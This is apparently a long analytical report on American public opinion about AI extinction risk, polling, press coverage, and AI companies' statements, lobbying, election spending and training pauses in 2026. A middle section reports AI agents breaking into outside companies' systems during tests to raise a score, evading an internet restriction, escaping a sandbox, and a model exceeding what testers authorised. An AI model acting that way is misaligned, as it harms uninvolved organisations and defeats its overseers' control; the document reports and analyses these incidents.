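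Extinction does not seem to dominate press coverage when researchers look at all kinds of AI risk. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compares several countries and finds that the press tends to emphasise socioeconomic and environmental risks, though the breadth of that category probably helps it rank near the top. The emphasis varies by country and, within the United States, by the outlet's politics, so Americans who follow different outlets may learn about different risks.

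The press also relies on a small number of experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites a 2019 study of 30 years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the media space. Readers who know the field only through these scholars cannot tell whether their colleagues agree with them. The 2019 study predates ChatGPT, and executives who now warn about AI may have changed the balance.

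Coverage of AI has grown sharply in recent years, according to several studies cited in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025). Trippenbach and colleagues report that, despite more coverage of extinction, online searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low after the 2023 open letters and the British safety summit. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides linked to chatbots. People can worry about extinction without searching for that phrase, but the difference suggests that reports of individual suicides moved them more than warnings about extinction.

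### Experts and the American public

In 2024 the Pew Research Center put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025) reports that 56 per cent of the experts, but 17 per cent of the public, expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But nearly six in ten of each group worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than too much.

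Pew Research Center's *Public and expert predictions for AI’s next 20 years* reports that 35 per cent of the public and 20 per cent of the experts thought AI was likely to cause "major harm to humans", while 18 per cent of the public and 46 per cent of the experts thought this unlikely. This was the survey question closest to AI safety arguments, but "major harm" could mean mass unemployment or a wave of fraud as well as extinction, so the figures are weak evidence of how many people accept an argument about catastrophe.

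Pew Research Center defined an expert as anyone in the United States who worked on AI and had presented or published at one of 21 conferences. These ranged from leading machine-learning and AI ethics conferences to trade events such as the AI and Big Data Expo, so some of the experts may sell AI for a living. Pew emailed 7,933 people for the expert survey, and about 13 per cent took part. It could adjust the public's answers to match the population but not the experts' answers to match the profession, because nobody knows the profession's make-up. Only 3 per cent of the people originally approached for the public panel were still on it and answered, so non-response bias could affect both surveys.

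Sixty per cent of the experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. This fits the explanation that material interests shape people's views, but people who already trusted companies may also have been more likely to work for them.

### Concern and priority

Pollsters asked Americans about extinction in several ways in 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could threaten human survival. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll for Politico that asked how large the risk was. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. The Argument's *25% of voters think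 AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports the magazine's own survey of 3,008 registered voters.

| Source | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| The Blaze (Politico poll) | 13–15 September | Size of the risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% moderate or greater, 37% significant or greater |
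| The Pulse of NH (ABC poll) | 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% high |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | Whether AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June | The voter's two top issues | 6% include AI |

Much of the range in poll results comes from differences in the questions. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent can sensibly be "somewhat concerned" about it, but should not call it likely. Newspapers blur such distinctions further. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two thirds of respondents to the Politico poll saw a "moderate risk", but only 26 per cent chose "moderate". The full 63 per cent includes those who chose something worse.

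Some changes to a poll's wording matter less. After the 2023 letter calling for a pause, YouGov repeated a question about AI ending the human race, this time without mentioning the pause first and with "impossible" as an available answer. The results hardly changed, with 18 per cent very concerned, 28 per cent somewhat concerned and 10 per cent saying it was impossible. AI came fifth among nine possible causes of extinction.

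The steepest drop is between the share of people who believe in the danger and the share who treat it as a priority. The Argument found that 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely, but 25 per cent of voters thought it likely and still left AI out of their top two issues. Only about 2 per cent both expected extinction and ranked AI that high, so most of the 6 per cent who prioritised AI must have had other reasons. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives. Voters may also think their vote can't prevent it, or may have agreed with a statement they had never considered before a pollster read it out.

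When Quinnipiac also asked which kind of harm worried people more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own. The public thus finds misuse more believable than loss of control, like many of the researchers Gates interviewed.

Public opinion of AI in general worsened early and then stayed much the same. Pew Research Center (2026) has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned. The share who were more concerned rose from 38 per cent in December 2022 to 52 per cent in the summer of 2023, and was 52 per cent again in June 2026. ChatGPT spread and both open letters appeared during that rise, so these figures can't be used to separate the effect of the product from that of the warnings. The hacking incident of July 2026 made no obvious difference. In September, 53 per cent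 told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Both polls asked about daily life, so people might have become more afraid of catastrophe without changing their answers.

### The distraction claim

The journal *Nature*, like some AI ethics researchers, has complained that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. In a 2023 editorial quoted by Price, it urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues point out that this claim depends on several causal steps. In one version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which draw attention away from present harms. But ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk, and it is not obvious that more investment would make people neglect present harms.

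Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, all American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. Participants saw five headlines, with their opening text, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or, in the control group, saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years and how much each would matter.

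| Effect of the existential headlines on ratings of | Scale | First experiment | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After a correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, only the first row and the +0.18 remain statistically significant. The headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe and, if anything, slightly more capable of causing everyday harm. The only sign of distraction, the −0.42, narrowly missed significance after the correction, and the third experiment, which was larger, did not reproduce it. The published figures for that experiment imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, so its results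 are much more consistent with no effect than with a fall of 0.42.

This is good evidence that a few headlines about extinction do not make readers indifferent to bias or misinformation. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, treats the whole distraction claim as refuted. But participants could rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, while newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, saying that the result is evidence against the distraction of individuals but does not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention. The experiments also measured opinions after a single exposure, so they do not show the effect of three years of such headlines.

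Testing whether warnings of catastrophe displace news coverage of present harms would require counting stories over time, and the result might depend on whether one counts the number of stories or their share of coverage. Suppose a newspaper ran 100 stories about AI in 2022, 40 of them about bias, and 1,000 in 2023, 200 of them about bias. The share about bias fell from 40 to 20 per cent, although the number of such stories rose fivefold. Testing the same claim on legislatures would require finding a bill on present harms that was displaced by one on catastrophe.

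### Party, sex, age and education

Women are more wary of AI than men are. In Pew's 2024 survey, 12 per cent of women and 22 per cent of men in the general public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The gap was wider among experts (36 and 63 per cent), so unfamiliarity with the technology cannot fully explain it.

Young people used to worry less about AI than older people but have caught up. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, up from 31 per cent in 2021. Concern about jobs is a more likely reason than fear of extinction, since the share of under-30s who expect AI to reduce employment rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes to AI had cooled most among young adults.

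Pollsters' summaries break these answers down by party and age more often than by education, but income is a rough substitute for education. In a June 2025 survey of five countries, people on lower incomes were substantially more concerned about AI's negative effects. Trippenbach and colleagues, who describe the survey, suggest that these people see AI as part of a system that already works against them, which is a version of the worldview explanation. Working in the industry seems to make little difference. YouGov found that 43 per cent of Americans who had ever worked in technology feared that some technology would end the human race, compared with 41 per cent of all Americans.

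Democrats are more worried about extinction than Republicans, but the gap varies by poll. In September's Politico poll, 17 per cent of both Trump and Harris voters thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Adding those who saw a significant risk brings the totals to 34 per cent of Trump voters and 43 per cent of Harris voters. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports, based on a poll from the same week, that opinions of AI don't closely follow party or age. In the ABC poll a month later, 24 per cent of Republicans and 40 per cent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction.

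The partisan gap may have widened as President Trump dismissed the warnings, which is what the worldview explanation predicts. But the polls asked different questions, and only repeating one of them would show whether it did. Trust in the parties provides better evidence of change. In April, Americans were roughly evenly split over which party they trusted more on AI. By October they favoured the Democrats by 26 per cent to 19, though 49 per cent trusted neither. Republicans also disagree among themselves. Fifty-four per cent say the government is doing too little to regulate AI, and those outside Trump's MAGA movement are evenly divided over his handling of AI.

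### Campaigns and the wider opposition

Few people campaign on the risk of extinction from AI. PauseAI, an activist group, wants to halt the development of the most powerful systems. In March 2026 a related protest, Stop the AI Race, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had offered an easier way to take part, a petition to ban the development of superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, all signed it. The petition drew support from a wider political range than the 2023 statement, and it asked for a specific policy.

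Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want stronger regulation, think campaigners should talk about something other than existential risk. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages, drawn from 18, and asked which was most compelling and which was least. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and existential risk came last of six themes. They write in the abstract that it came last in every demographic group, but in their results it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. The method only compares messages with one another, so a message that loses every comparison might still persuade people who heard it alone.

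Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by saying that people avoid thinking about death. That fits poorly with the 27 per cent of voters who readily told The Argument that extinction was likely. Their other suggestion, that people engage more with dangers they can connect to their own lives, fits better. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is an awkward case because it did change public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War.

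Some AI safety insiders distrust a popular movement, even if it would bring in more people. Anton Leicht, an AI policy commentator, told Transformer that a coalition against everything people dislike about AI might drop existential risk, and that a badly run one could damage the experts' credibility. The Center for AI Safety ran into a version of the second problem with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman. It parted with him after little more than two weeks, when clips emerged of him saying that the public's proper reaction would be to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the work down.

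Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, argues that the safety community cannot match the industry's money and influence without allies who care about jobs, surveillance or children. The ABC poll supports his argument, as 66 per cent of Americans opposed building new data centres, twice the share who saw a high risk of extinction. A coalition could therefore slow AI down even if most of its members had never accepted an AI safety argument. But those members might be satisfied if electricity became cheaper or the data centre were built in another town, which is roughly what Leicht fears.

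## AI firms: statements, lobbying and costly acts

A handful of companies decide how fast to build advanced AI, and in autumn 2026 the heads of several of them said they were building it too fast. A company risks little by saying so, but a law it supports could pass and restrict it, and it can lose sales by holding back a product. Companies that made similar statements that autumn had lobbied for different laws and made very different sacrifices.

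### The call for a slower pace

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*: "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." AI systems had begun to help build their successors (recursive self-improvement), and he thought this had drastically sped up progress since the summer. He was also alarmed that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

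Amodei proposed that every leading company let independent evaluators work inside it with much the same access as employees. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, and that democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to letting the evaluators in. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets other people check what Anthropic does but does not slow the company down. Slowing down depended on rivals, who might need an antitrust exemption before they could discuss it.

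Altman agreed the same day and promised evaluators the same access to OpenAI. Musk, whose company xAI competes with both firms, wrote only "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to Yeni Safak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei’s call to slow frontier development*, and connected it with his company's proposal for an industry standards body. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, backed independent auditors but added that a handful of companies must not control the technology.

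Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, was less enthusiastic. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he implied the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and cited Meta's decision to delay its own Muse model. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips that train advanced AI, had already sided with the doubters in June 2025. He said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI, and accused him of thinking it so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Amodei denied ever saying so.

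On 30 November, Amodei (2026) made the proposals more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which set out principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier. These companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside tests, admit evaluators and meet safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities. They would also have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) puts the wait at about 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend.

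A few hours later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI systems may become. OpenAI would set the thresholds largely by perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (lower is better). A developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. At the first, the main question would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI began publishing its own perplexity figures, although rivals could learn from them. Companies would have to agree on which text to use before their scores could be compared, because some text is easier to predict.

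### From SB 1047 to national rules

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, undergo audits and be able to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill in letters. OpenAI said that such rules should come from the federal government. Meta was concerned that developers would stop publishing models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them.

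Anthropic asked for amendments, including one to stop the state from penalising companies before any harm had occurred. After the legislature made many of the changes, Anthropic told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Musk supported the bill, but Newsom vetoed it.

The letters don't fit well with the theory that large developers want regulation to burden smaller rivals. SB 1047 would have imposed high fixed costs and applied only to expensive models, yet the largest developers opposed it. The developers that supported it, Anthropic and Musk's xAI, were well behind OpenAI at the time. The pattern fits better with companies protecting their revenue, though OpenAI could also have sincerely preferred one national law to fifty state laws.

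In September 2026 OpenAI asked for binding national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Whether such rules would make companies safer depends partly on whether they override state law. Suppose California requires a test for biological weapons and Congress passes a law without one. If the federal law is a minimum, companies still have to do the test in California. If it overrides state law, they don't, so a weak national law could leave them with fewer duties than no national law.

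Amodei wants a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obeyed every AI regulation. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but doubts that risk assessments will accomplish much if companies write them only to satisfy the law. His example is Anthropic, which wrote one safety framework to comply with SB 53, California's narrower 2025 law, and kept another as its own policy.

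### Election spending

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, were also divided mainly over state and national rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that Leading the Future started in August 2025 and copied the methods of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic helps to fund the opposing network, Public First. The figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which was published before two of Leading the Future's races were decided.

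| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light national regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates elected | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |
| Primary involving Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's candidates won 85 per cent of their races and Public First's won 59 per cent, but Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The Bores primary is more informative. Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress, lost even though Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him. More than two fifths of the $50.7 million the networks spent on primaries went to this race, according to the figures in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI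 Super PAC* (2026), a summary of an analysis by The Intercept.

Only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the original analysis, attributes the retreat to the discovery that voters of both parties disliked AI. Leading the Future said that money has more effect in primaries, where candidates are less well known and still forming their views on AI, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. Both explanations could be true.

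Neither network's spending shows what AI companies as a whole want, because people who made money from AI funded both sides. People within OpenAI also disagreed. Brockman gave $25 million to a group seeking light regulation in the same year that his company called for mandatory rules, then cancelled a second donation of the same size after OpenAI employees objected. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts total political giving by Andreessen and Horowitz at $116 million, most of it to Republicans, but donors on that scale have reasons to give besides AI.

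### Evidence of influence

Donations show what companies and their owners want from politicians, who may not deliver it. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the governor-elect of Florida, who then supported state AI rules that the group's funders oppose. But blocking a law is easier than passing one. As the group's spokesman pointed out, AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop it.

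Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting (influencing which problems officials consider), 13 mentioned advocacy and 10 mentioned industry's influence on academic research. The experts worried mainly that companies' influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals over others. They were at least as concerned about companies that oppose rules as about the large companies that want them, which tend to be the focus of public debate about AI and regulatory capture. The study records the opinions of 17 people, so it cannot measure how often companies succeed in influencing policy.

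Capture is difficult to prove even with complete records. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask anyone who alleges it to say what policy would have served the public, and to show that the actual policy shifted from this towards the industry's interests and that the industry intended and worked for the shift. Congress has not passed a law like the one Amodei wants, so critics can so far only accuse him of attempting capture. They also have to say what a law in the public interest would contain, which depends on how dangerous AI is.

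### Agents that reached outside systems

Incidents in 2026 gave companies new evidence about that danger. In July, during a test of their cybersecurity skills, OpenAI's agents entered systems belonging to two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, though no one had told them to. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes this as an attempt to get a higher score. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into three organisations' systems during tests its staff had set up incorrectly (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). In September an OpenAI agent evaded a restriction on internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot.

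Nobody was hurt in the July incident, and Amodei says it did little economic damage. Like the boat-racing program that circled targets for points, the agents were pursuing a score, but they did it by attacking strangers' computers. This supports one part of the loss-of-control argument, that systems will pursue their goals in ways nobody intended, but it doesn't show that agents want to survive or to rule anyone.

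Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that it does not matter whether such incidents come from an uncontrollable technology or from ordinary negligence, since the safety problem is real either way. But the cause matters for predicting what happens next. Companies can correct negligence with better-designed tests and stricter isolation. If agents are instead getting better at evading isolation, those measures will work for a shorter time with each new model.

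### Pauses and withheld models

OpenAI stopped some training soon after the July break-in, which Altman called the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". On 18 August it announced a pause in part of its latest models' training. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that this followed an unreleased model's escape from its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The pause lasted a little over two weeks, and in early September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of users.

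In a second, wider pause in September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model had not reliably kept to what testers had authorised it to do. This is OpenAI's clearest sacrifice, because the model was nearly ready for sale and the company gave up the revenue after paying for most of the work. But customers might have sued over a model that exceeded its instructions, so holding it back could also have been cheaper.

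OpenAI may also have given up less by pausing than it seems. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Computers that are not training a new model can often serve paying customers. How much OpenAI gained would depend on how many machines it could switch from training to serving customers.

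Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The racing argument supports this change, but Anthropic also gave up its most expensive promise at a time when keeping it might have mattered.

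Yet Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June, and Amodei later estimated that the delay had used up a large part of a lead of several months. In August, after its own incidents, Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks. It also postponed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half its lead. The real loss is smaller, because smaller-scale research continued (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

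Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, since only the company knew the original date and it will decide when its safeguards are good enough. It also notes that Anthropic kept releasing products, with new models on 22 September and 9 November. But Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed in October. A false statement there could lead to lawsuits, so Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date. According to the prospectus, the delay was meant to prevent theft of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Preventing theft makes misuse less likely, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable property.

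Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. Safety and security research is exempt, and the company decides what counts. It has moved dozens of engineers into safety, security and related work, and plans to move over 100 more. Moving them means giving up work that could have made models more capable, and it is harder to reverse quickly than a promise.

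The other companies have given up less in public. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of Amodei's essay. Meta can cite the delay of Muse. Export controls have cost Nvidia sales in China, but the government imposed them, so the lost sales are not evidence that Nvidia accepts any argument about safety.

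### Evidence, liability and rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused work within weeks of their own agents' break-ins. They may have learned something about the danger, or they may have feared being held responsible for the next break-in. Google and Meta could read the same published reports, but their agents had not broken into Hugging Face, and neither company announced a comparable pause in training. This suggests that public evidence alone was not enough to make companies stop. The comparison doesn't show which motive mattered to OpenAI, because the July incident gave it reason to fear liability and also let its staff examine their agents' behaviour much more closely than anyone at Google could.

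Anthropic's delay to pretraining is a little better for distinguishing worry about AI risks from fear of lawsuits. Amodei says that no incident or credible threat of one prompted the delay, so Anthropic had no recent victim to compensate. Worry about future theft or misalignment explains the delay more naturally than fear of a particular lawsuit, although Anthropic will soon have thousands of new shareholders who might sue it.

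Companies matched their rivals' statements quickly. Altman promised access for evaluators on the same day Amodei did, and OpenAI published its November proposals within hours of Amodei's second essay. Amodei says he encourages this sort of imitation. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. On this account, companies copy safety practices to compete for staff rather than because they agree with the safety arguments, though the practices may still reduce risk.

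Rivals have been much slower to match one another's pauses. Shortly before Amodei's first essay, Altman told employees that OpenAI might slow down in coordination with other laboratories, according to Siddiqui. In July more than a thousand employees of leading companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes how researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute mathematically modelled a race between two players. In one case, both players would rather pause, but each fears that the other will keep going. The public statements of Anthropic and OpenAI fit this case well.

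Two companies in that position need a way to check on each other. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks the same as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside the building could tell the difference, which is a good reason for Amodei to start with them even though evaluators alone do not slow development. thezvi says that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised, because both have trade secrets to protect. If so, the two companies have so far fallen short on even the least demanding step, though they have gone further than their competitors.

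### Interests, company by company

President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. Both assume that companies pursue profit, but they disagree about whether the regulation would be profitable, which may vary by company.

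The theory that companies deny risks to protect revenue doesn't fit Anthropic, which makes its money from AI but warns about it more than anyone. The theory that Anthropic wants to hold back rivals fits better. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that when Amodei called for a slower race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. In 2023, when Anthropic was a newcomer, he did not support a pause. Amodei says the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much, and compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Both the technology and Anthropic's position changed between 2023 and 2026, so his change of mind is consistent with both his own explanation and the theory about rivals.

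The details of Amodei's waiting period would help decide between them. Suppose Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival and finishes a model on 1 January. A 90-day wait would prevent it from using the model to build the next one until 1 April, when the rival finishes an equally good model. If the law applies only to models that advance the frontier, the rival needn't wait, and Anthropic loses its lead. If the law applies to every model of that quality, the rival must wait until the end of June, and Anthropic stays ahead. Someone trying only to protect Anthropic's lead should insist on the second version.

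Two of Amodei's other positions are harder to explain as self-interest. The cost of liability tends to grow with sales, so a market leader should want to limit liability, but Amodei wants to preserve it. Lawfare reports that he has also repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies that are not at the frontier. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of a video start-up, replies that rules aimed at companies with many lawyers still let those companies shut out new competitors. His worry is reasonable, but it applies only to start-ups that grow large enough to compete with Anthropic, and most never will.

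The founders' beliefs matter too. Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, five years before he co-founded Anthropic and gained a commercial interest in the subject. This is good evidence that self-interest did not create his concern, although self-interest may influence which remedies he prefers. Anthropic could be both a "Baptist" and a "bootlegger" in Yandle's terms, meaning that it supports regulation on moral grounds and also stands to profit from it.

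Safety statements can also serve as advertising. Fudan University describes Anthropic's refusal to let the US military use its model for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons as part of the company's brand. Amodei's November essay mentioned that Claude, Anthropic's model, had helped the company replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the day it appeared. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent that morning, but the essay may have had little to do with it, because an index that many funds copy was adding the company that day. Advertising is a much weaker explanation for disclosures of break-ins, and it can hardly explain why OpenAI shelved a finished product that the company couldn't trust.

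OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 looks like a way to protect its revenue. Its later call for national rules could be an attempt to burden rivals, particularly those that let anyone download their models, because nobody can monitor a model running on someone else's computer. But OpenAI's November statement asks for standards that accommodate different technical approaches, and its change of emphasis followed incidents that embarrassed it. Altman also said in September that a stock market listing in 2026 would be "ill-advised" given safety concerns, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Forgoing the money from a listing would be a large sacrifice, although the company's finance chief had already been talking about a 2027 listing.

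Google earns most of its money from advertising, so it could afford a slower race better than companies that depend on selling models. It endorsed a slower race but kept releasing models. The standards body it proposed might cost it less than a law with penalties. This behavior is consistent with a company that accepts the argument for slowing down but will not do so alone, or with one that only wants to sound responsible.

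Meta fits the prediction that companies which give models away will resist regulation. Being behind in the race doesn't explain its position, because xAI was also behind and Musk endorsed the slowdown. He had commercial reasons to endorse it, since a pause would help xAI catch up and Anthropic is a major customer of his data centres. But he had also funded AI safety work in 2015 and supported SB 1047. It is nearly useless to explain support for a slowdown by saying that leaders want to stay ahead and followers want to catch up, because that would account for any company's support.

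Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz fit the theory most easily, since both oppose rules that would hurt them. Slower development would reduce orders for Nvidia's chips, and the export controls that Amodei lobbies to keep restrict the company's sales to China. Andreessen Horowitz invests in many start-ups, which are least able to bear the fixed costs of regulation. But both companies might oppose the same rules if they had examined the safety arguments and found them weak, so their interests are no better evidence against their sincerity than Anthropic's listing is against Amodei's.

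Anthropic has promised to extend its delay if its safeguards are not ready in January. If a rival releases a better model before then and Anthropic still waits, self-interest will be a much less convincing explanation for the delay. If the company resumes on schedule, outsiders will need the embedded evaluators' findings to know whether the safeguards were ready.

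## Workers inside and outside AI laboratories

Laboratory staff and other workers have both protested about AI. Laboratory staff mostly warn that people could lose control of it, while unions are mostly worried about jobs. Many laboratory employees also own shares that could make them rich, whereas other workers may lose pay, privacy or their jobs because of AI.

### What the July letter asked for

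More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* when it appeared on 28 July 2026. They warned of "a real risk" that AI will improve faster than people can understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, leaving out that request let people sign even if they thought it too early to intervene, and it also helped that the organisers wrote "pacing" instead of "pause" and did not spell out the full extent of the existential danger.

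Seventy people on the launch list of *Pacing the Frontier* explained why they had signed. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned attempt to one improvised in a crisis. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* concludes that the signatories do not agree with one another. They all repeated an argument about loss of control, but they evidently believe it to different degrees.

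### Who signed

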